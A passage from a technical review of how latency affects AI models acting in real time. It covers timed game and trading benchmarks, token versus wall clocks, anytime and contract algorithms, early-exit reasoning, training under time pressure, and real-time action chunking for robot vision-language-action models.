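where L is the latency, H is the length of the call, and K is the number of stretches during which the right decision stays the same. (L has to be shorter than each stretch.) In a two-minute call with ten such stretches and a latency of three seconds, a perfect model is correct only 75% of the time. GPT-6 Astra at low effort gave the right answer 99.9% of the time when lateness did not count. Averaged over faster and slower versions of the tasks, its decision in use was correct 49.5% of the time.

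For a model that also makes mistakes, the result is roughly the product of two numbers:

share of time correct ≈ accuracy ignoring time × share of time the answer is still current

More reasoning raises the accuracy and reduces the share of time the answer is current. It pays only if the proportional gain is larger than the proportional loss. Lin and Wang tested two smaller OpenAI models with and without reasoning, and the effect went in opposite directions:

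| Model | Accuracy ignoring time, without → with reasoning | Share of time correct, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 43.5% → 89.9% | 30.9% → 45.5% |
| Terra | 81.9% → 95.8% | 55.5% → 52.1% |

Reasoning more than doubled Luna's accuracy, which easily outweighed the delay. Terra was already fairly accurate, so reasoning raised its accuracy by only 14 points, or 17%, while the delay cut the time its answers were current by about 20%. Terra's overall result declined slightly. The decline is small enough to be chance, but the extra accuracy did not improve the result.

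This also means reasoning becomes less worthwhile as the ordinary model improves, if the delay stays the same. To set the effort in advance, a designer would have to estimate both factors for each situation, including how soon the world is likely to change.

### Speed without judgement

If delay does so much damage, a designer might choose the fastest model. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, using a simulated stock market and the fighting game Street Fighter. They varied the model's size and the number of bits that store each weight, not the length of the reasoning. Using fewer bits makes a model faster but less accurate.

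In the stock market, faster traders got better prices. Kang and colleagues gave each model $10,000 and one day of prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares:

| Model | Latency | Gain or loss in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| 14 billion weights, 8 bits | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| 14 billion weights, a fifth of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| 14 billion weights, two-fifths of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | +12.9% |
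| 14 billion weights, all layers at 4 bits | 489 ms | 0% |
| 7 billion weights, 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion weights, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The large model earned more as it got faster, until the compression damaged its decisions. The smaller model lost money, and lost more when it ran faster. Kang and colleagues point out that responding sooner does not help a trader whose decisions are bad.

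In Street Fighter, the best model had 3 billion weights and answered in about 200 milliseconds. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so answering faster than that doesn't help. A model half that size answered in 142 milliseconds and did worse. The exact trading figures are a poor guide to real trading, because they come from one day and two shares, and Kang and colleagues chose the rule that made prices worse for slow traders. The finding that the best model lies between the fastest and the most accurate is more likely to hold elsewhere, since it appeared in two very different tasks.

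Pan and colleagues saw something similar among ten models that pick from a list of options. All took less than a second, but their average scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The two best models had 27 billion weights each and took longer than most of the others.

Fast models also fail in a different way. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the failed attempts on the real clock and assign each a main cause. Of 2,326 failures, it attributed 41% to poor handling of time:

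- In 19%, the model deliberated for too long. In a board game with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, then kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds.
- In 13%, it acted when it should have waited, or the reverse. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to the right, waited one second and crashed.
- In 9%, it failed to notice that something had changed. In a booking task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruises, and missed an update that reopened one of them.

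The three models without an adjustable effort setting, including Jev, almost never deliberated for too long. Doing so accounted for 0.7% of their failures, while misjudging whether to act accounted for 26%, about twice the share for the other models.

The 41% figure could be too high, because a model may overlook an update through poor visual perception rather than too little time. It could also be too low, because Astra put another 20.6% of failures in a category for unfinished attempts, which includes some caused by slow servers. Astra was also one of the models tested, and each failure could be assigned only one main cause.

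People did not outperform the models on every kind of task either. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, who made five attempts at each task in total. In the games, they succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the website tasks, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Participants could read the instructions beforehand for as long as they liked, but Tang and colleagues think unfamiliar rules slowed them down. So the website tasks probably test how quickly detailed rules can be understood, and the games are a better test of reacting to movement.

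### Combining quick and slow reasoning

Quick models misjudge situations and slow ones miss deadlines, so designers have tried using both. Wen and colleagues tested this approach in their three games, which measure time in tokens. The player crosses lanes of traffic in Freeway, has to reach food before it disappears in Snake, and cooks with a partner who acts independently in Overcooked. Each game has three difficulty levels.

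Wen and colleagues compared two simple agents. The planning agent uses DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and thinks for as long as it needs before producing a series of moves, even if the game advances several steps in the meantime. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek's V3, which does not reason at length, and chooses one move at every step. When the games were made harder, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, where 1 is the best score any agent reached. It tended to go for the nearest food even when that led into a trap.

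The planning agent, by contrast, coped well with difficulty when it had time, but its score collapsed as the games sped up. In one game of Snake, the snake moved while the agent was planning. The agent followed its old plan without accounting for that movement and steered the snake into a wall.

Their combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at the same time. R1 keeps planning without interruption. Near the end of each step, V3 looks at the newest state of the game, reads whatever R1 has written so far and chooses a move. V3 can therefore use R1's ideas before R1 has reached a conclusion. At medium difficulty, the three agents had these average scores:

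| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent does twice as well as the reactive agent at 16,000 tokens per step, but far worse at 8,000, when the game runs twice as fast. A designer who tested it only at 16,000 would miss this drop.

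Planning alone did slightly better than AgileThinker when there was plenty of time, and the reactive agent did slightly better on the easiest games. AgileThinker also runs two models at once, so some of its advantage could come from extra computing power. Wen and colleagues checked this by making the two models share limited capacity. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, still well ahead of either simple agent. A more practical limitation is that V3 has to read R1's unfinished reasoning, and many companies do not show their own models' reasoning.

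One option that takes less compute is to run only the reasoning model and cut it off at a token limit. R1 scored 0.01 with a limit of 4,000 tokens, compared with 0.39 for V3. With a limit of 8,000, it scored about 0.29, mostly because it did well in Overcooked. Wen and colleagues report that R1 usually produced a useful move only when it finished within the limit. When it was cut off, it generally produced no move, even though it had done most of the reasoning, and the game applied the default.

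Telling a model its limit beforehand did not solve this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a setting that limits its reasoning tokens, but it often exceeded the limit. In Freeway, it scored 0.76 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, 0.09 with 8,000, zero with 4,000, and 0.12 with reasoning turned off. Training may work better than a setting, and Schneider and colleagues train models on tasks that keep changing while the model reasons.

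Slow models can also prepare fast reactions in advance. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it wrote programs that monitored the screen and clicked for it. In the game with the moving keyboard, its program found and clicked keys within 200 milliseconds. Astra's pass rate at full speed rose from 9% to 31%. This works only if the model can foresee what the program will need to recognize. In Wen and colleagues' tests, R1's programs did well in Freeway, which a standard search method can solve, but scored no more than 0.23 in Snake at medium difficulty.

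Pan and colleagues moved the slow reasoning to the breaks between games. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score with the clock running rose from 13.51 to 24.19, higher than the score of any model they tested without such instructions. The method requires returning the game to an earlier state and trying again, which is often impossible with a physical machine.

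### Why two clocks rank models differently

A token clock does not depend on the hardware, but models do not always rank the same under it as under a real clock. Tang and colleagues ran six models on both, with the token clock advancing the simulated world by one second for every 64 tokens.

Two of the six, GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, are streaming models, optimized to respond quickly to continuous input. At high effort, they came third and joint fourth on the real clock but fifth and sixth on the token clock. The token clock counts the same amount of time per token for every model, which removes the advantage that fast servers gave the streaming models on the real clock.

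A token clock also leaves out time when no tokens are being produced, such as queues, network delays and input processing. This matters most for short answers. At low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 60% of the tasks with the clock paused, 54% on the token clock and about 27% on the real clock. Most of its losses in real time therefore came from delays that the token clock does not count.

For long answers, a token clock can instead overestimate the time taken. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds, or about 120 per second, in the board game where it missed the ten-second limit. A token clock running at 64 tokens per second would have counted more than 23 seconds.

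The choice of clock can reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. Higher effort raised Kimi K3's score from 24% to 36% on the token clock but cut its average in half on the real clock. For Claude Opus 5, higher effort lowered scores on both clocks, including a drop from 44% to 30% on the token clock. Developers of Kimi K3 who relied on the token clock would have chosen the wrong effort setting for the servers in the test.

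Wen and colleagues found much better agreement. When they repeated their games in real time, AgileThinker again beat both simple agents in all three. Their agents used models from the same provider, and each step lasted six minutes, so small delays hardly mattered. Their fitted line for running time includes a constant of about 335 seconds. Over a 100-step game, that would add a little over three seconds per step, less than 1% of the step's length. In the tasks by Tang and colleagues, three seconds is long enough to miss several screenshots.

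Unlike a real clock, a token clock can be used to estimate how a model would do on faster hardware. Tang and colleagues varied the number of tokens per simulated second at low effort. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64 and 56% at 128, compared with 62% when generation took no time. Most of the losses caused by delay would disappear if the model ran fast enough and nothing else slowed it down. But it failed more than a third of the tasks even with no delay, and the test does not cover long reasoning at the higher speeds.

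### From games to physical machines

In these tests, the same model often succeeds at a task when the environment pauses while it reasons and fails when the environment keeps changing. None of the tests involves a machine that could injure someone, but the comparison still applies to such machines because it does not depend on the environment being a game. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a model that scores higher on an untimed test will make a robot safer.

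The size of the effect is harder to generalize to physical control, which is more difficult than the games in some respects. Pan and colleagues gave their models written descriptions of the game, which removed the delays and errors of processing camera images. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, carrying out a click took no simulated time, whereas brakes and motors need time to work. A screenshot every second would also be far too slow for many vehicles, since a car at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres between images.

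The games are harsher in other respects. Most of the agents had only one model, whereas many robots with a slow planner also have a faster controller to keep them out of trouble. Some robots can also stop to gain time, but the agents often could not, because Mario keeps running towards the enemy. The models were general-purpose, and many ran on shared commercial servers, while a car can carry a small model trained for driving, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge.

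Success rates are also a poor measure of safety because they count missing a cinema seat the same as driving off the road. Two models could each complete 70% of the tasks, while one fails harmlessly and the other crashes. The number of attempts is also too small to show that a model is safe. Even if a model had succeeded in all 150 of its attempts in Realtime-Bench, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2%, at the 95% confidence level. A car that makes one such decision every minute could then average more than one failure per hour.

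## Stopping a computation early and deciding when to stop

A machine often has to act at a time that can't be predicted. It then needs a program that can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer. Computer scientists have studied such programs since the 1980s, and their results help show what a reasoning model loses when it stops early and how to choose when to stop.

### Anytime algorithms

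An anytime algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs, and a user can stop it early. The name comes from *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988). In the paper's example, a robot sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. Once an object clears the partition, the robot has to classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. Sometimes the robot has one object to study, and sometimes several arrive close together.

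A performance profile plots the quality of a program's answer against computing time. Most ordinary programs have a profile with a single step, because they give no answer until they finish. Dean and Boddy consider such programs adequate when the available time hardly varies and other events rarely compete for it. The profile of an anytime algorithm rises gradually, and the first second often improves the answer more than the tenth.

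Diminishing returns make it easy to divide time between several problems. If the robot has two objects in view, it should work on the one whose profile is rising faster. Dean and Boddy give an algorithm that allocates time by this rule in small slices, working backwards from the last deadline. With small enough slices, the resulting plan is as close to the best one as the designer wants.

Their analysis covers only one processor and assumes that programs can pause and resume with almost no overhead and that more computation never makes an answer worse. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problems that arise when a system combines several anytime algorithms. For example, if a robot's vision program gets more time, the path planner starts with a better map but has less time to plan.

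### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Some anytime algorithms must be given their running time before they start. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) calls these contract algorithms and contrasts them with interruptible ones, which can return an answer at any time. A contract algorithm uses the given time to choose its settings, such as how fine a grid to plan on. If the deadline comes early, it may have no answer. Contract algorithms are still popular because they are often easier to design and maintain.

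Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The machine runs it for 1 second, then starts again with a contract of 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on, and keeps the answer from the longest finished run. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the machine has spent the time but does not have the answer yet:

| Run about to finish | Time elapsed | Longest finished run | Ratio |
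|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.875 |

In general, when a run of length 2^k is about to finish, the elapsed time is 2^(k+1) − 1 and the longest finished run lasted 2^(k−1). The ratio is

(2^(k+1) − 1) / 2^(k−1) = 4 − 1/2^(k−1)

which is always below 4. So from the end of the first run onwards, the machine has an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm would have given in a quarter of the elapsed time. A processor four times as fast would fully make up for not knowing the deadline.

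Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each run is r times as long as the previous one, the ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Slower growth wastes time on answers that later runs replace, and faster growth loses more work when an interruption cuts off a long run. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 1999 that no sequence of runs on one processor achieves a ratio below 4.

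More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best possible ratio with m processors is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

This gives about 2.6 for two processors, 2.1 for three and 1.5 for eight. None of this ensures that the answer is good enough to act on, and if the deadline comes before the first run ends, the machine still has no answer.

### Mandatory and optional work

Real-time engineers deal with that last problem by guaranteeing a minimum acceptable result. In imprecise computation, each task has a mandatory part, which must finish to produce that result, and an optional part, which refines it. If the deadline arrives during the optional part, the system uses the result as it stands. The thesis *Scheduling hard real-time jobs that allow imprecise results* studies how to schedule such tasks when they repeat. *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Liu,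 Lin and colleagues, 1991) presents the technique as a way to prevent timing faults and let quality decline gracefully.

Only the mandatory part needs a proven worst-case execution time, as long as the scheduler can cut off the optional part. In the scheduling examples, the robot's hazard check shares a processor with a motor loop and a perception task. If the check had a mandatory part of 20 milliseconds, response-time analysis would guarantee an acceptable result within 38 milliseconds. Up to 40 milliseconds of optional work would still fit before the check's 100-millisecond deadline.

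*Approximation algorithms for imprecise computation tasks with 0/1 constraint* describes a common way to measure the error from stopping a task early, which is to take the length of the optional work left undone. This suits methods that get closer to the answer with each step. It suits a search for a collision-free path less well, because a search stopped three-quarters of the way through may not have found any path. The "0/1 constraint" covers such cases by requiring each optional part to run completely or not at all.

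For a language model, the mandatory part could be a short answer without reasoning, and the optional part could be a chain of thought whose answer may replace the short one. The machine then always has an answer to act on, but in the worst case it is only as safe as the short answer.

### How long to think

A machine with an interruptible program still has to choose when to stop it. Eric Horvitz, in the late 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, treated computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss caused by the delay. The machine should keep computing while that value is positive and then act.

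Suppose a decision made after t seconds of thinking is right with probability q(t) = 1 − 0.6e^(−t/2). It is right 40% of the time at once, 72% after 1.5 seconds and 96% after 5.5 seconds. Suppose also that it is still useful with probability e^(−λt), where λ measures how fast the world changes. If a right and useful decision is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the expected value is

V(t) = (1 − 0.6e^(−t/2)) × e^(−λt)

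Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping time:

t* = 2 ln(0.6(λ + 0.5)/λ)

When λ is 0.2 per second, a decision stays useful for 5 seconds on average, and the best stopping time is about 1.5 seconds. When λ is 0.02 per second, those times rise to 50 seconds and about 5.5 seconds.

| Thinking time | Value at λ = 0.2 | Value at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 s | 0.53 | 0.70 |
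| 5.5 s | 0.32 | 0.86 |

In the faster world, a machine that thinks for 5.5 seconds does worse than one that answers immediately, even though it decides correctly more than twice as often. The break-even point is about 4.2 seconds. If λ is 0.75 or more, any thinking lowers the value.

A car may go from an empty road to a busy junction within a minute, so no single time budget suits it. In this example, using the slow world's budget in the fast world leads to a loss of 0.21, and using the fast world's budget in the slow world leads to a loss of 0.17.

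The example treats a wrong decision as harmless, which is often false for a physical machine. If a wrong decision that arrives in time does as much harm as a right one does good, the best stopping time at λ = 0.2 rises from 1.5 to about 2.9 seconds. If stale decisions also do harm, the best stopping time falls again. The designer needs to know how much harm each kind of failure does, as well as the two curves.

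### Are reasoning models anytime algorithms?

Software can stop a language model after any token, but a reasoning model stopped partway through its chain of thought has not yet given an answer. Unless it is made to answer early, it has the single-step profile of an ordinary program, with no usable result until it finishes. When Wen and colleagues cut off DeepSeek's R1 after 4,000 tokens, it scored only 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that didn't reason.

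The usual remedy is to force the model to stop reasoning and answer. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced a simple way to do this, called budget forcing. When the model reaches its token limit, the software adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Final Answer:", as *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes. The model then has to answer from whatever it has written.

Researchers can also use forced endings to measure a performance profile. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers give the model a question and the first B tokens of its own reasoning, close the reasoning, and ask for the answer. Repeating this for different values of B produces the profile.

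In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave several open models mathematics and programming problems and cut off their reasoning at points from 10% to 90% of its full length. Accuracy generally rose with later cuts, so they conclude that the models behave almost like anytime algorithms. One model, Magistral, sometimes did slightly better when interrupted late than when allowed to finish.

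The forced answers often took much longer than expected. On hard problems, the models went on reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, they reasoned in the comments of the code. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Because of it, a token limit on the reasoning limits the response time only if the answer has a limit too. Forcing the model to begin its answer in a fixed format shortened the mathematical answers but made them less accurate.

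In one example, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters was asked for a person's age in a puzzle. It answered 12, then wrote an explanation that gave 24. A control loop that acted on the first answer would have used a number that the model's own explanation contradicted.

Asking models to hurry was also unreliable. They usually wrote less, but on hard problems two of them sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic. In one lottery problem, the model correctly counted 115 winning draws but then rushed and gave the probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115. Telling a model to reason in brief notes from the start raised the rate of panic on competition mathematics from 3.8% to 13.1%.

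Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, found larger departures from anytime behaviour. They forced answers after 200 to 1,600 tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The table compares each model's average accuracy over all these limits with its accuracy at the largest one:

| Model | Mathematics, average → largest limit | Science, average → largest limit |
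|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 11.1% → 24.0% | 63.5% → 69.8% |
| Grok-3-mini | 75.2% → 80.6% | 90.4% → 99.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 43.9% → 32.0% | 51.5% → 44.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22.7% → 16.5% | 43.5% → 28.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% → 17.1% | 46.4% → 39.3% |

A model that scores below its average at the largest limit must have scored higher at some smaller limit. More reasoning therefore made the last three models' answers worse over part of the range, which contradicts Dean and Boddy's assumption. The Anytime Index, the summary measure Zhang and colleagues propose, hides such declines because at each limit it counts the best score reached so far. A machine in use cannot go back to its best earlier answer because it cannot identify which one that was.

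The declines are avoidable in principle. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier part of a chain of thought remains available after the model writes more. A model that always drew the best conclusion from its own text could ignore the later part, so extra reasoning would not hurt on average. But ordinary training rewards only the answer at the end of the full reasoning, and models get no practice at answering from an unfinished chain.

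Qi and colleagues supplied that practice by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They asked it for an answer after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, capped each answer at 128 tokens, and rewarded correct answers at each point. Their model beat one with standard training at every limit they tested. Other changes in the method explain part of this gain, since a version whose reasoning they rewarded only at 8,000 tokens also beat the standard model. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticizes the fixed mix of limits for not adapting as the model improves.

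Such a model can continue its reasoning after a trial answer, so it avoids the factor of four that comes from starting again with each contract.

The alternative is to tell a model its limit in advance and treat it as a contract algorithm, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded such limits in the games of Wen and colleagues. *TimeStampEval* (2025) found the opposite in a search task, where the model typically used 1,000 tokens or fewer even with a limit of 20,000. Unused tokens do no harm if the answer is right, but a limit that the model may overrun or stop far short of gives a designer little control over when the answer arrives.

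Many reasoning models come close to being anytime algorithms when their reasoning is forced to end and the length of their answer is capped. But the curves are averages over many problems, and on any one problem the answer may change from right to wrong as the reasoning continues.

### Stopping when the answer seems ready

Early-exit methods try to stop a model as soon as it has found its answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) looks for the point where the final answer first appears in the reasoning. Other methods have the model give trial answers and stop it when it is confident enough in one of them.

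*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a small program to predict a model's answer from its internal activity. On some easy questions, the program could predict the answer with high confidence from the first step, although the model then wrote that it needed to recall the facts. Stopping the model when the program reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and saved 68% of the tokens.

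Stopping early also saved time in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), where accepting intermediate answers cut the average time per question from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds. The number of correct answers fell only from 654 to 652 out of 768. The system stopped 369 runs early and accepted a wrong answer in 25 of them, but letting the model continue would have corrected only two of those.

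A model repeating the same answer is a less reliable signal to stop. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that one in nine stops based on this signal, 216 in all, fixed on an answer the model would later have abandoned. Further reasoning would have corrected the answer in 155 of these cases, while stopping saved a correct answer that the model would have lost in only 16. The difference from the previous result may come from the signal, the questions or the model, so a designer would have to measure the error rate on their own task.

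A more basic limitation of early exit in a control loop is that it shortens the average run but does not limit the longest one. In the *Selective Reasoning* test, 399 of the 768 runs were not cut short. A model that is unsure what to do at a junction will keep reasoning, because none of these signals depends on how soon the car will get there. In the terms of the worked example, early exit estimates q(t) and ignores λ. It can free time for other work, but the machine still needs a way to force a run to end.

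### Training with the clock running

Schneider and colleagues wanted a model that takes both into account. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on three tasks in Frogger and three in Snake. They kept a fourth task in each game for testing.

Their method changes ordinary training in three ways. First, the model trains in games that keep moving while it reasons. Second, the software inserts each new game state into the model's context as it reasons, so the model can change its plan before it acts. Third, the interval between game steps shrinks in stages. It starts at 1,600 tokens and shrinks every 40 rounds, by about 20% each time when the target is 50 tokens.

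The table shows the reward in Snake, where 1 is the maximum, as Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time:

| Training | Trained tasks: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | Unseen task: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| New states added during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
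| Pressure raised in stages | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

At 50 tokens per step, the reward on the trained tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.85. Most of the gain came from training while the game kept moving. Raising the pressure in stages added 0.25 on the trained tasks at this speed but only 0.03 on the unseen task, in which the snake has to eat numbered items in order. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above, so the table does not show what the later changes would achieve alone.

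The second change is relevant because the models Wu and colleagues tested often handled new information badly. When an update to the problem arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%, often because the model treated the update as suspect and kept working on the old version. Training on tasks full of such updates may teach a model to use them, although a new position in a game is easier to take into account than a change to a mathematics problem.

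Schneider and colleagues also trained a model with budget forcing, which had to move before every update. On the unseen Frogger task, a round trip across the traffic, the two models compared as follows:

| Model | Tokens per step | Won | Lost through a bad move | Lost while still reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Full method | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
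| Budget forcing | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Full method | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

Budget forcing did slightly better when there was plenty of time. At the fastest speed, it never lost a game by being late, but it lost three-quarters of its games through bad moves. The model trained with the full method could let a step pass when it needed to think, and it won almost three times as often. So when a model is forced to stop early, a decision that would have been late can be wrong instead.

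AgileThinker, the two-model agent that did well in the tests by Wen and colleagues, averaged only 18% of the reward on the unseen tasks, compared with 83% for the full method and 61% for budget forcing. Here it relied on a small model trained only in games that pause until the agent acts, and the steps were far shorter than in the games of Wen and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AgileThinker would perform with a stronger model and more time.

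Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that raising the pressure in stages requires control over the speed of the environment, which nobody has in the physical world. A robot's designers could do it in a realistic enough simulator. The experiment also covers only one small model in two-dimensional games with a token clock. The trained model offers no guarantee, since at the fastest speed it lost almost one game in five while still reasoning.

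### The cost of deciding when to stop

Deciding how long to think also takes time. If a machine has 1.5 seconds to think and spends one of them working that out, it has only half a second left. Deciding whether that calculation was worth doing would take more time, and so on indefinitely.

Checking whether to stop takes time, which can noticeably reduce the value of the result. Suppose the machine in the worked example pauses for 0.2 seconds after every half second of thinking to check whether to continue. At λ = 0.2, the best achievable value falls from 0.53 to 0.48, so the checks are worthwhile only if they improve the machine's decisions by more than that. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* criticizes earlier reports on early exit for leaving out the tokens that the checks use.

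Dean and Boddy leave the time such decisions take out of their calculations. They argue that it is negligible because their rule for dividing time is simple and the robot has only a few events to consider. This argument is sound when the rule is a short formula. A processor can compute the stopping time t* in far less than a millisecond, but asking a language model how long it should think could use up all the time available.

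Designers can also do most of the work in advance by measuring performance profiles during testing and storing the best stopping time for each situation in a table. The stored times need not be exact, because the value changes little near its peak. At λ = 0.2, stopping anywhere between 1 and 2 seconds gives a value within about 0.01 of the best. Training such as that of Schneider and colleagues also does much of the computation before the machine is in use.

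A program that has to check its progress as it runs can plan for the time those checks take. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996), in *Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving*, work out when to check as well as when to stop, so the program checks only when the information is likely to be worth the delay. The method in *When Is Thinking Enough?* is cruder and skips further checks for a set number of tokens.

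In practice, a timer can end the regress of deciding how long to spend deciding, because it stops the computation at a fixed moment without any reasoning. This works well when a quick measurement shows how urgent the situation is, as distance and speed do for a car approaching a wall, but less well when judging the urgency requires understanding the scene. If the car needs a slow model to tell whether the object ahead is a cardboard box or a child, it cannot find out beforehand how long the model may run, so the timer has to be set as if the object were a child.

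## Acting while a slow model is still thinking

A timer can end a computation at a set moment, but the robot still has to act until then. Robots that run on VLAs usually continue with the movements from the model's previous run. This keeps the motion smooth, but the robot is always following a plan made for an earlier moment.

### Stopping to think or thinking while moving

π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, produces action chunks of 50 movements for a robot that makes 50 per second, so each chunk covers one second. The robot usually carries out only the first part before it switches to a new chunk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, explain that a robot responds less to new information if it follows each chunk for longer. If it switches often, it moves more jerkily, because successive chunks may not agree.

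The simplest method is to stop and wait. The robot takes an image, stands still while the model runs, carries out part of the chunk and stops again. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the model takes about 150 milliseconds to run. A robot that makes 20 movements per second then pauses for three steps after every eight, so it stands still 27% of the time. The pauses also make the robot move differently from the demonstrations the model learned from, which can lead to mistakes.

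Alternatively, the model can start its next run while the robot is still carrying out the current chunk. If the new chunk arrives before the old one runs out, the robot doesn't have to pause.

Overlap works only if the chunks are long enough. Suppose each run takes L seconds and a new run starts every P seconds. A chunk arrives L seconds after its image and must last until the next chunk arrives P seconds later, so it must cover at least P + L seconds from the time of the image. If the computer can do only one run at a time, P is at least L, and the chunk must cover at least 2L. With one-second chunks, each run can therefore take at most half a second.

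Alpamayo 1, the driving model that took about 4 seconds per run on a desktop computer, would need an 8-second path, but its paths cover only 6.4 seconds. The car would have no path for about 1.6 seconds out of every 4. A model that reasoned for 20 seconds would need a 40-second chunk, and the first half would be out of date when it arrived.

### Why the new chunk doesn't fit

At 50 movements per second, a model run of 100 milliseconds lasts five control steps. When the new chunk arrives, the times for its first five movements have passed, so the robot has to start with the sixth. If it started with the first, it would repeat motion it had already made.

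Even if the new chunk starts at the right point, it may not suit the situation. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) separates three problems. The new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one, it relies on an old image, and the robot can't correct its movements while following it.

Black and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an obstacle. The current chunk takes the robot's arm over the obstacle, but the model's next chunk goes under it. Either chunk would work if followed from the start, but the arm is already rising when the second one arrives, so the arm has to change direction violently. Averaging the two chunks makes the change gentler but steers the arm towards the obstacle. When Black and colleagues added 100 milliseconds of delay on a real robot, two averaging methods made the robot shake so much that its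 protective stop switched it off.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' own method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. Many VLAs generate movements by starting with random numbers and refining the whole chunk together in several passes, often 5 or 10. Image generators work similarly and can fill in a missing part of a photograph so that it matches the rest, a technique known as inpainting. Real-time chunking uses inpainting with these VLAs, taking part of the new chunk from the old one and generating the rest to match.

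In one of their examples, a chunk has 16 movements and the model takes four control steps to run. The method divides the new chunk into three parts:

- The robot will carry out the first four movements from the old chunk while the model runs, so the method freezes them at their old values.
- The next seven also appear in the old chunk, but there is still time to change them. The method pulls them towards their old values, strongly at first and then more weakly.
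- The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the model generates them freely.

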